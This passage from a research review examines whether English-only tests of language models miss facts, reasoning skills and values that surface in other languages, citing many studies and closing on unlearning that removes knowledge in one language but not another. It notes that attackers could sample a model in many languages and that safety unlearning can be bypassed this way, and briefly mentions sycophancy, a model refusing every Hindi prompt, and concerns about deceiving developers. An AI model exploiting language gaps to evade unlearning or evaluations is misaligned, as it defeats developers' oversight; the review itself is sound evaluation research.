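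They support it less for a model trained mainly on another language. Martins and Dunn cite evidence that a Chinese version of Llama worked mostly in Chinese regardless of the input. An English test might put such a model at the same disadvantage as a Chinese test puts LLaMA 2. The written thinking of GLM and Qwen3, which come from Chinese developers, is mostly in English, but that doesn't establish which language their middle layers work in.

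If recall fails because the model doesn't recognise the subject, an English test would miss facts about things that have no settled English name. A model might know the torque settings for an old Soviet tractor but not recognise the tractor's name as spelled in an English question. Testers could easily deal with this by adding the original name in brackets, a name that someone working from Russian documents would already have.

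Separate storage would be a bigger problem, because an English test would then miss facts that the model had read only in Russian, even when it recognised the tractor. Repeating the question in English would help little. The test should miss the most facts from sources in Russian, Chinese or Arabic, and fewer from sources in German or Spanish. Separate storage could also explain why a fact developers have removed in English sometimes survives in another language.

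Existing data could test this prediction. When Diskind and colleagues let the model choose its languages, it gave about 9 more facts per hundred on ECLeKTic than with repeated attempts in English. If separate storage explains the difference, most of the extra facts should have a source language that uses another script. If the extra facts are spread evenly across scripts, the cause is probably something else, such as the step of considering where a fact comes from.

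Technical facts might cross between languages more easily than local ones. Chemical formulas, computer code and part numbers usually look the same and mean the same thing in Russian and English manuals, so they could give a model shared tokens that a monastery's name does not. But Gaber and colleagues found that sharing only part of the vocabulary did little to help facts cross between languages, so a few formulas in an otherwise Russian text may not be enough. A tester could check this harmlessly with the tractor manual by asking in English about some parts listed by number and others listed only by a Russian name. If shared notation helps, the model should do better on the numbered parts, and the gap should be larger than when the same questions are asked in Russian.

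## Whether reasoning and other skills depend on language too

Dangerous-capability tests involve both recalling facts and using skills such as reasoning, but the evidence in the last two sections was almost entirely about facts. A mechanic recalls a fact when she remembers the torque setting for a bolt on an old Soviet tractor, and uses a skill when she reasons from the symptoms to work out why the tractor won't start.

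Skills may depend less on language than factual recall does, for two reasons. A model might see an obscure fact only a few times in training, all in Russian, but it sees arithmetic and deduction in vast numbers of documents, in every language with much text. This gives it many chances to learn a method that works in all of those languages. A question that tests a skill also contains much of the information needed to answer it, so the model has less to recall. But developers teach models to reason at length using mostly English examples, which could make that skill depend on English.

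Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, compared the two directly. They trained four older models of about 7 billion parameters on a task in one language, usually English, and tested them on it in nine others. Their measure resembles ECLeKTic's transfer score but corrects for guessing. If $r$ is the share of the model's right answers in the first language that it also gets right in the second, and $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly, then

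$$\text{transfer} = \frac{r-g}{1-g}.$$

With four options, a model that keeps 85% of its right answers scores 80%.

On puzzles that required no outside knowledge, such as adding numbers, reordering word lists or drawing conclusions about invented places, transfer often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine languages. The exceptions were mostly languages that a model handled badly. On general-knowledge questions, transfer was much lower when the model had to supply the facts, and rose as the researchers put more of them in the prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest that models use the same mechanisms for reasoning across languages but store knowledge separately by language.

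An English test would find a skill that the model learned in English, so transfer from other languages into English matters more here. Hu and colleagues also trained a model in German, Chinese, Arabic and Hebrew, and its ability to solve the puzzles transferred about equally well whichever language it had learned them in. But the puzzles were very simple, and the model had just practised them.

### Thinking in English

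English has a clear advantage on much harder tasks. Tam and colleagues controlled which language a model reasoned in by writing the first word or two of its reasoning, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish. The model then usually continued in that language. The table shows the average percentage of questions that four models answered correctly on 32 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional fields.

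| Language of the question | Thinking in English | Thinking in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0 | – |
| Spanish | 83.8 | 78.7 |
| Chinese | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| Japanese | 80.8 | 74.0 |
| Korean | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Swahili | 48.8 | 35.3 |

The models scored no lower on Spanish and Chinese questions than on English ones, as long as they reasoned in English. On Swahili questions, they scored 34 points lower than on English ones even when reasoning in English, presumably because they misread the questions. Reasoning in Swahili lowered their scores by about 13 more points.

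The loss was larger in mathematics, but it varied widely between models. On a set of 500 competition problems, the weakest of the four models scored 27 points lower on average when it reasoned in the language of the question. QwQ-32B lost 5 points on average, but it scored one point higher on Spanish problems when it reasoned in Spanish.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six models in 11 languages. When they told a model which language to think in, it often reverted to English or Chinese. When they also began its reasoning with a sentence in the requested language, it nearly always used that language, but its accuracy usually fell. The strongest model, Skywork-OR1 32B, dropped from 44.8% to 29.6% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and from 53.6% to 39.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On MGSM, which consists of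 school math word problems, it dropped only from 75.4% to 71.9%. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, though they still lost a good deal on the harder tests.

Thinking in English can also introduce mistakes. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hindi problem about a man who writes two letters a week to each of three pen pals. QwQ-32B solved it when thinking in Hindi, but when thinking in English it mistranslated the problem as two letters in total and got the answer wrong. Saji and colleagues estimate that translation errors caused 30% of the wrong answers from English thinking on MGSM in high-resource languages and 77% in low-resource ones. Their estimate relies on another model's judgment, which agreed with human annotators about three-quarters of the time. A question already in English needs no translation, so these errors give little reason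 to think that an English test understates a model's skill.

Some of English's advantage comes from how developers train models, so it could shrink. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes recent work that trained models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of performance. But the advantage has not disappeared. *DeepSEA* (October 2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reported that asking models to reason in English always worked at least as well as asking them to reason in the local language. The choice of language affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

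Many models reason in English by default, even when the problem is in another language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) finds this with translated mathematics problems and argues that multilingual reasoning benchmarks therefore often measure reasoning in English.

### Tasks on which English is not the best language

In *One ruler to measure them all*, the study of 26 languages mentioned in the second section, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) hid sentences containing a "magic number" in book-length texts and asked six models to find the number. With the longest texts, the models averaged 88% in Polish and 83.9% in English, which came sixth. Chinese came fourth from last with 62.1%, although one of the model families had been trained heavily on Chinese.

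The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers used a different book for each language. The German book mentions that a character lives 1,600 metres above sea level, and one model gave 1600 as the magic number. The prompt also allowed the answer "none", which models often gave even when the text contained the number. OpenAI's o3-mini-high did this especially often, and on the longest texts it scored 67% in English and 92% in Polish. In an average of six models, that difference alone would put English about four points behind, roughly the whole gap.

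*A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) found that models often do best on programming tasks when the prompt is in a language in which the task was first published. It used tasks from AtCoder, a contest site that publishes in Japanese and English, and LeetCode, which publishes in Chinese and English. Translating AtCoder prompts into English improved the performance of open models by 3.2% but worsened that of closed models by 5.3%. Models may have seen the original tasks and their solutions in training, so the better results in the original languages could come from memory of particular problems rather than a better grasp of programming.

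In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) avoided contest problems for a similar reason. They gave three older models 460 tasks from real software projects in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Chinese prompts consistently gave the best results for Python code, but this advantage did not fully carry over to a second set of Python tasks, and no prompt language stood out for Java. If Chinese gave models better access to a general skill at Python, it should have helped on both sets.

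English tests can also miss a skill because of their subject matter. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming tasks about problems specific to software in other languages, such as text encoding. The best of six leading models solved 63.1%, and the models ranked differently than they did on general coding tests. Translating an existing English test would not reveal this weakness, because the tasks have no direct English equivalent.

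Most of the evidence suggests that agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, do better in widely used languages. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models on the same 699 tasks in 23 languages. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51.3% of tasks in high-resource languages, 48.1% in medium-resource ones and 44.8% in low-resource ones, and the other four models showed the same decline. English is one of seven languages in the high-resource group, so these averages don't show whether models did best in English. *LoWAgent* (2026) compared English directly with five low-resource languages and found that web-browsing agents did better in English. It warns that testing only in English can greatly overestimate how well agents work in other languages, which is the opposite of the concern about hidden capability.

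In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal, Feng and Leung (2026) had one agent extract information from a text and another use it to answer a question. Accuracy fell by 13 points on Spanish tasks and 30.6 points on Hindi tasks when the agents had to communicate in English. The model was small and old, and some correct answers may have been marked wrong because the system translated its answers back and graded them on exact wording. Still, agents working from a Russian manual might do better if they kept their notes in Russian.

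### Seventeen attempts at the same question

A model might still solve some problems in a second language that it fails in English, whatever its average scores. *x1* (2026) found that on MGSM, thinking in another language solved roughly 3–9% of problems that thinking in English got wrong, depending on the language. But a second attempt in English could produce a similar result. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would fail on the first attempt and succeed on the second for $0.1 \times 0.9 = 9\%$ of problems.

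Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger apparent effect in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* They gave three models of about 70 billion parameters the GPQA questions in 17 languages. The models' usual accuracy was about 45%, but at least one of the 17 answers was right for about 90% of the questions. A single English attempt therefore seems to show only half of what the models can do.

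GPQA questions have four options, however. If somebody guesses at random 17 times, the chance that at least one guess is right is

$$1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 99\%.$$

Random guessing would therefore have scored higher than the models on this measure. They scored only 90% because they tended to repeat the same wrong answers, and that score is almost no evidence of what they know.

As controls, Gao and colleagues also gave the models 17 attempts at each question in English and 17 attempts at English paraphrases of it. Using 17 languages beat both by about 8 to 10 points. Most of the apparent 45-point gain therefore came from making more attempts, which a tester could do in English alone.

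The paraphrases matter because translating a question changes its wording as well as its language. If rewording the question in English helps as much as translating it, the change of language has added nothing. The next table shows results for four attempts, as percentages averaged over every choice of four languages or four English runs from the 17.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | LLaMA 3.1 70B | R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B |
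|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one right, repeated English** | 65.9 | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| **At least one right, paraphrased English** | 66.7 | 68.7 | 71.1 |
| **At least one right, four languages** | 70.0 | 70.2 | 75.5 |
| **Majority vote, repeated English** | 53.6 | 49.8 | 62.9 |
| **Majority vote, paraphrased English** | 52.8 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| **Majority vote, four languages** | 51.7 | 48.8 | 60.0 |

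With four attempts, changing languages scored only one to three points higher than the better of the two English methods. Four random guesses would include the right answer 68% of the time, and two of the three models scored below that when asked the same question repeatedly in English.

Choosing the best languages after seeing the results would exaggerate the gain. The best four languages for Qwen2.5-72B reached 74.3%, but the best four of its 17 English runs reached 71.2%, even though those 17 runs differed only by chance. Anyone who reports results for the best languages should compare them with the best English runs.

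### Why a same-budget control may not be enough

The control equalizes the number of attempts but not the variety of answers. Suppose a model is guessing on a question with four options, and its English attempts land on two of them. They have a 50% chance of including the right one. If its attempts in other languages land on three options, the chance rises to 75%, even though the model is still guessing. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing thinking languages produces more varied outputs than repeated sampling in English.

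Variety could therefore explain part of the 8 to 10 points. It would also explain why the choice of languages made fairly little difference and why machine translations worked about as well as human ones. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that certain languages make up for errors in others, and they identify French as one of these for all three models on GPQA. Both explanations may be partly right, and multiple-choice questions are a poor way to tell them apart.

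Mathematics problems with open answers avoid most of this difficulty, since random guesses are rarely right. Two of the same researchers, with a different team, used such problems in a later paper, *ExpLang* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They gave English problems from three tests to three sizes of the model Qwen3. Each size attempted every problem 12 times thinking in English and 12 times thinking in other languages. The table shows the percentage of problems that the largest version solved at least once.

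| | Problems | 12 attempts in English | 12 attempts in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH-500** | 500 | 93.0 | 95.4 |
| **OlymMATH (easier part)** | 100 | 25.0 | 31.0 |
| **AIME 2025** | 30 | 33.3 | 40.0 |

Results were better in other languages than in English in eight of the nine comparisons across the three model sizes, even though the average attempt was less accurate in eight of the nine. On AIME, the difference for the largest model is two problems.

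This is better evidence that changing the thinking language can help with a skill, because the questions stayed in English and guessing had little effect on the scores. But to save money, the researchers stopped each attempt after 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the length the model normally allows. English attempts on OlymMATH averaged 4,085 tokens, so the limit must have cut nearly all of them short. Attempts in other languages were slightly shorter, and some may have succeeded only because they finished in time. The largest model also did not use the requested language in a third to a half of its attempts, which might have made the benefit look smaller. Rerunning the test with the normal limit would help settle this.

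### Picking out the right answer

A model's ability to produce the right answer in at least one language is usable only if someone can tell which answer is right. If a chemist asks a model a four-option question in 17 languages and the answers cover all four options, one of them must be right, but she still doesn't know which.

Majority voting did not reliably do this. In the table for four attempts, voting across languages scored worse than voting across repeated English attempts for all three models, and adding more languages lowered the score further. When other languages help, often only a few of them produce the right answer, so the majority outvotes it.

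Asking the model to judge its own answers generally worked even less well. Qwen2.5-72B picked its English answer 42% of the time when that answer was right and 39% when it was wrong. For its Thai answer, the figures were 7% and 6%. The model's choice depended much more on the language of an answer than on whether it was correct. R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B was better at recognising right answers and gained from using several languages. Gao and colleagues also let models choose which language to use, but the models nearly always chose English when it was allowed.

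The problem is clearest with yes-or-no questions, because two attempts that disagree always include the right answer. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, had models judge whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. Sampling judgments in several languages produced at least one right judgment more often than sampling the same number in one language. But on a test of commonsense reasoning, a majority vote across languages lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 67% to 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

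Fu and Lu had more success when they showed the model its conflicting judgments, with the reasons for each, and asked it to reconsider. This raised accuracy on the same test to 73%, compared with 69% when the model reconsidered in one language. So disagreement between languages can be useful without an answer key, although the gains tended to be smaller in high-resource languages.

How much this matters for safety depends on how easily an attacker can check an answer. Someone attacking a computer system can run each piece of code and keep whatever works, so one success in 17 may be enough. A laboratory procedure is harder to check because a failed attempt can take weeks and use up materials, so 17 conflicting procedures might be less useful to a novice than one.

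### Skills compared with facts

The evidence for hidden skills is weaker than the evidence for hidden facts. On open factual questions, changing the language gave Diskind and colleagues' model about 9 more answers per hundred questions than the same number of attempts in English. The gains on the two larger mathematics tests were about 2 to 6 points, under a limit that cut many attempts short. The gain on GPQA was as large as the gain on factual questions, but guessing on multiple-choice questions could account for some of it.

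Researchers also have a better explanation for hidden facts than for hidden skills. A model that stores a fact separately in Russian may be unable to reach it from an English question, but Hu and colleagues found that simple reasoning transferred easily between languages. Even the gain on GPQA may have come partly from facts, since its questions require expert knowledge of science. Testers could check this by adding the relevant facts to each question, as Hu and colleagues did. If the advantage of using several languages then disappeared, the models had lacked knowledge rather than reasoning ability.

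For many practical tasks, the more plausible worry is the one raised in the second section, that a model reasons well in English but can't recall one necessary fact that it could recall in another language. The model would then fail an English test of the whole task, even though it had the skill and had stored the fact.

Such failures would matter most in long agent tasks, where the evidence is also thinnest. Kuang and colleagues ran every task three times in each of 23 languages, so their data could show which tasks a model completed in another language after failing in English. But the model had 66 attempts at each task in the other languages and only three in English, so a fair comparison would need another 63 English attempts per task.

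## Values and conduct that shift with language

Tests of facts and skills have an answer key, so a tester can mark a model wrong if it misdates the Javanese inscription when asked in German. There is no such key for values, so neither answer is a mistake if a model agrees in Spanish that adult children have a duty to care for sick parents but disagrees in German.

Such a shift has several possible explanations. The model may tend to judge or act in a way that a test in only one of the languages would have missed. It may be adapting to the views of the language's usual speakers. The translator may have changed the question, for example by choosing a Spanish word for "duty" that is weaker than the German one. Or the model may answer inconsistently in every language, so that asking twice in German would have produced the same disagreement.

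Capability tests look for the most that a model can do, so one success in any language counts. Values have no such maximum, so testers can only measure how often a model gives each answer under each set of conditions. If a model gives one sexist answer in Hindi and 99 egalitarian ones in English, it hasn't revealed what it "really" thinks. This matters for alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

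### One speaker or many

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) asked whether a model behaves like one polyglot, who would give the same opinion in every language, or like a crowd of people who each speak one language and might disagree.

They took their questions from the European Values Study, a large survey of public opinion, because human translators had already translated it. They matched 142 questions across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and used the 24 that had a five-point scale, typically from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". To separate the effect of language from inconsistency, they asked each question with the answers in all 120 possible orders, with letters or numbers as labels, and with three different endings to the prompt. Across the eight languages, each question had 5,760 versions.

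Most of the 30 or so open models they tried were too erratic to study. Only seven gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time on a first set of ten questions, where random choice would give 20%. For those seven, Labat and colleagues measured how much knowing the language helps to predict the answer:

$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L).$$

Here $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about the response, in bits, and $H(R \mid L)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the language is known. If a model always agreed in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, knowing the language would remove one bit of uncertainty.

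With answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, had 0.84 bits of uncertainty on average. Knowing the language removed 0.19 bits, so language accounted for about a fifth of the model's inconsistency. For the other six models, the share ranged from about a sixth to a third.

Labat and colleagues conclude that language predicts a model's answer better than the order of the options does. This holds only after they adjust for the difference in number between the 120 orders and the eight languages. Before the adjustment, order reduced uncertainty about the answer slightly more than language did in four of the seven models. Changing the language therefore affected these models about as much as shuffling the options, a change unrelated to values.

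The effect of language also depended heavily on the question. It was largest for questions about work and family, such as whether people need a job to develop their talents and whether children have a duty to care for ailing parents. When asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B most often agreed in two languages, disagreed in three and stayed neutral in three. But all seven models, in all eight languages, rejected the idea that employers should favour men over women when jobs are scarce. They were nearly as consistent in accepting same-sex parents and taxes to prevent pollution.

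The researchers suggest that training models to be harmless may explain this pattern, since that training covers discrimination and environmental damage but barely touches on leisure. If so, models express consistent values across languages only on the subjects their developers trained them on. The evidence comes from older models that had to pick an option without any reasoning.

### Whether the shifts follow the speakers

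If models adapt to culture, their answers in Arabic should move towards those of Arabic speakers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this across seven languages and 13 countries, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries about religion, politics and morality.

Let $B$ be a model's answer in English, $R$ its answer in another language, and $H$ the spread of answers from people interviewed in that language. With $d$ as a distance between 0 and 1, the shift is $d(R,B)$, and the movement towards the speakers is

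$$d(B,H) - d(R,H).$$

A negative result means the model moved away from them. The researchers also asked each model to predict how a person from a given country would answer.

| Model | Shift from language alone | Movement towards speakers, language alone | Movement towards speakers, when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
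| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the models' answers, but for three of the four models the answers moved slightly away from the views of people who speak that language. The models' predictions of those views did move in the right direction, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the result. This is fairly strong evidence against interpreting such shifts as cultural adaptation. The shifts may be partly noise, since the number of responses works out to one per question, country and prompt type.

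A smaller study of Chinese values supports the same conclusion. For *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used stories in the newspaper *People's Daily* to write dilemmas in which one option upheld a value such as patriotism or the rule of law. None of the four open models they tested scored highest for these values in Chinese. Mistral-7B scored 63.6 in Chinese, against 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. It is a small model trained mainly on English, so its low Chinese score may just reflect poor comprehension of Chinese.

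Other researchers have found that models lean the same way in every language. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On questions from the World Values Survey, their similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking in a group's own language raised a model's similarity to that group by only 0.04.

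Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, report a similar default in 10 models and 11 languages. The models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan in every language. Telling a model which country's perspective to take brought its answers closer to that country's values than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt.

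### Similar advice, different emphasis

Surveys can make small differences look important, so it helps to look at the advice models give people. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) paid translators to put 15 questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each question three times in each language.

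The answers were mostly liberal and secular in all six languages. A woman whose husband had hit her was told that it wasn't her fault, and a parent who disapproved of a gay son was told to listen and reconsider. One exception involved a user who wanted to attend a protest that her sister thought was dangerous. DeepSeek helped her reassure her sister when asked in English, but in Chinese it also discouraged her from going. ChatGPT did not discourage her.

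Piper also gives an example of how easily chance differences can be mistaken for cultural ones. Asked in Chinese which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first, whereas in English it started with tolerance. But DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance when asked in Chinese, which is evidence against attributing ChatGPT's shift to a difference between Chinese and Western values.

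An informal test from March 2026 found larger differences in newer models. The tester had two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) rate each topic 20 times, from 0 to 100, by how important and beneficial it was to society. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, abortion and premarital sex, and higher scores to religion. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less. Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly uniform scores in most languages but refused every time in Hindi.

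The Arabic results look like cultural adaptation, but the Chinese ones don't. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, even though Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese people consider it less justifiable than Americans do. The tester warned that translation can change the meaning of a question, that one number is a crude summary of a judgment, and that testing a few topics in four languages can't show that a model has a coherent set of values in each. The results are also compatible with Piper's, because a model could lower its score for homosexuality by ten points in Arabic and still give the parent of a gay son the same advice.

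### Writing about politics

Language makes a clearer difference when models write about China. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked four models to write letters, reports, novel plots and other texts about 60 political issues, using 36,000 prompts per model in English and Chinese. Another model judged whether each text was for or against. The table shows the percentage of entirely favourable texts.

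| Model | China, in English | China, in Chinese | US, in English | US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 | 30.2 | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3 | 29.5 | 4.1 | 9.2 |

All four models wrote entirely favourable texts more often in Chinese than in English, on both Chinese and US issues. On Chinese issues the increase was 10 to 23 percentage points, and mostly or entirely negative texts became less common. On US issues the increase was only 5 to 8 points, and the share of mostly or entirely negative texts from the two Chinese models rose from 19% in English to about 30% in Chinese. A more upbeat style of writing in Chinese can't explain the rise in negative texts. The gaps between languages were especially large for subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's handling of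 COVID-19.

Across all the issues, the language of the prompt mattered slightly more than whether the model came from an American or a Chinese company. Lim and Röttger did not investigate the cause, but people write very different things about Xi Jinping in Chinese and in English. A model may be reproducing the opinions in its training text for each language, much as it recalls a fact more easily in the language of the fact's source.

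### The language of the story and the language of reasoning

When Piper used Claude in a chat window, she noticed that it thought about her questions in English and then translated its answer. If other models do the same, this might explain why she found so little variation. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately.

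They collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 more from a Chinese collection. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. Nine models judged every dilemma under four conditions, with the story in English or Chinese and the reasoning in English or Chinese. Let $Y(s,t)$ be the percentage of stories in which a model blames the narrator, when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $t$. The effect of the reasoning language is

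$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(\text{EN},\text{CN}) - Y(\text{EN},\text{EN})| + |Y(\text{CN},\text{CN}) - Y(\text{CN},\text{EN})|\Big),$$

and the effect of the story language swaps the two roles.

Changing the reasoning language moved the percentage by 7.16 points on the Reddit stories and 6.88 on the Chinese ones. Changing the story language moved it by 3.46 and 3.34 points, about half as much. Models were generally more lenient in Chinese. The shift varied widely between models. It was less than 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and more than 20 for Baidu's Ernie 4.5.

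On the Reddit stories, however, changing the reasoning language flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the story language did, and on the Chinese stories it flipped fewer in most models. Presumably, a new story language changes verdicts in both directions, so the changes largely cancel out in the average, while reasoning in Chinese mostly makes verdicts more lenient. Averages are the right measure of whether a model is stricter in English, but they can hide how often two users with the same problem would get different verdicts. The flips measure this, and they affected between 16% and 36% of verdicts, depending on the model.

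Li and colleagues also examined what lay behind the verdicts. They had models rate how strongly each story involved considerations such as harm, equality and loyalty, and fitted

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d m_d,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model blames the narrator and $m_d$ is the rating for consideration $d$. The coefficient $\beta_d$ shows how much that consideration affects the verdict, and $\beta_0$ shows how severe the model is in general. The order of the coefficients stayed nearly the same across the four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. Severity changed much more. The researchers call this "calibration drift" and think it should be easier to correct than a change in priorities.

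That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the order of only seven considerations. The paper also claims, based on individual examples, that reasoning in another language brings out "genuinely different moral frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with a change in severity alone. To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers also told the models that they were native Chinese speakers, which might have encouraged them to play a role. Adding an instruction to apply English moral standards reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The models also wrote only about a quarter as much when reasoning in Chinese, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts.

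Some differences in moral judgment may come from models' poor proficiency in a language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of 13 open models with those of native speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. A model that had switched to Arab or Indian values should have agreed more with Arab or Indian people. However, the best-performing model's reasoning did differ in Hindi, where it appealed more to duty, while in every other language it relied mainly on weighing consequences.

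### People judging in a foreign language

People also make different moral judgments in a foreign language. In 2014, Costa, Foucart and colleagues reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language* that people were much more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when using a foreign language. The paper suggested that a foreign language provokes weaker emotions.

Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the effect when saving five people meant pushing a man off a footbridge, but not when it meant diverting a trolley. A foreign language dulled people's emotions in both cases, so emotion couldn't explain why only one judgment changed. They propose that a foreign language makes it harder to access social and moral norms. On this account, the effect is partly a failure of recall. An Italian who learned as a child, in Italian, that one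 doesn't push people off bridges would recall the rule slightly less easily in English.

A meta-analysis described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, found the effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. The effect also seems to depend on proficiency. Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024), in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, found that moral rules lost more of their influence when people were less proficient in the language. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish well since childhood.

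Li and colleagues compare the models' leniency in Chinese with this research. The resemblance is loose, because being willing to push a man off a bridge is different from excusing a rude relative. Weak proficiency doesn't explain the results very well either, since the most affected model was Ernie, which comes from a Chinese company. Li and colleagues tested only one pair of languages, so the models may be lenient in Chinese specifically or in any language other than English. Repeating the experiment in Arabic and Hindi would help distinguish these possibilities.

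### Warmth in Hindi and rigor in Russian

Most of this evidence comes from survey questions and invented tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* described how Claude responds in real conversations. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice about a job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude versions and 20 languages.

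A Claude model labelled which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, appeared in each response. Anthropic then reduced these values to four scales based on which ones tended to occur together: deference to caution, warmth to rigor, depth to brevity, and candor to execution. Execution here means giving a polished, confident answer instead of dwelling on uncertainty. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

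Claude's responses were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour, politeness and praise for users' ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and requests for evidence. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

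Anthropic doesn't know the cause. It suggests that training may instil the intended values less effectively in languages with less data, or that the text available in some languages is disproportionately professional. It also doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable, since a blunt reply that seems normal in one language may be rude in another.

The four scales capture only 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The labels may also be unreliable, because a model that responds differently in Hindi may label Hindi responses differently too. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule it out. Different people wrote the Hindi and Russian conversations, and the adjustments may not account for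 every difference between them. A direct test would give Claude the same business plan in both languages and compare the flaws it points out.

### What carries over from English alignment tests

A model that firmly rejects sex discrimination or refuses to blame a victim of domestic violence in English probably does the same in other widely spoken languages. Labat and colleagues found nearly complete agreement on discrimination in older models, and Piper found the same in newer ones. A model's moral priorities may also carry over, but this is less certain, and the evidence comes only from English and Chinese.

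Rates and pass marks need retesting in each language. Suppose a developer requires a model to object to dishonest plans at least 90% of the time, and it does so 93% of the time in English. A shift of seven points towards leniency, the average that Li and colleagues found for the reasoning language, would lower the rate to 86% in Chinese, and the model would fail even if its priorities were the same.

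Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are also good candidates for repeating in other languages. Anthropic found Claude most likely to challenge assumptions in English and Russian, so an English test may understate its sycophancy in some other languages. Tests of political even-handedness need repeating too, and they should include writing tasks as well as multiple-choice questions.

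Translating the prompts may not be enough, since the language of reasoning had the larger effect on average verdicts. English results are more likely to hold across languages if a model always reasons in English than if it reasons in the user's language. As with tests of skills, reworded English questions would be a useful control.

Alignment researchers worry most about conduct such as deceiving developers or sabotaging a task, and none of these experiments gave models an opportunity to do either. A model's opinions about work and family are weak evidence of whether it would falsify a test result when working in Korean.

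## Knowledge removed in one language and still reachable in another

When a model fails a question in English, a tester usually can't tell whether the model ever knew the answer. Unlearning experiments avoid this problem because researchers first teach the model the facts. They then train it to forget those facts in one language and ask about them in others. Anything the model still answers in the other languages is knowledge that a test in the language used for unlearning would miss.

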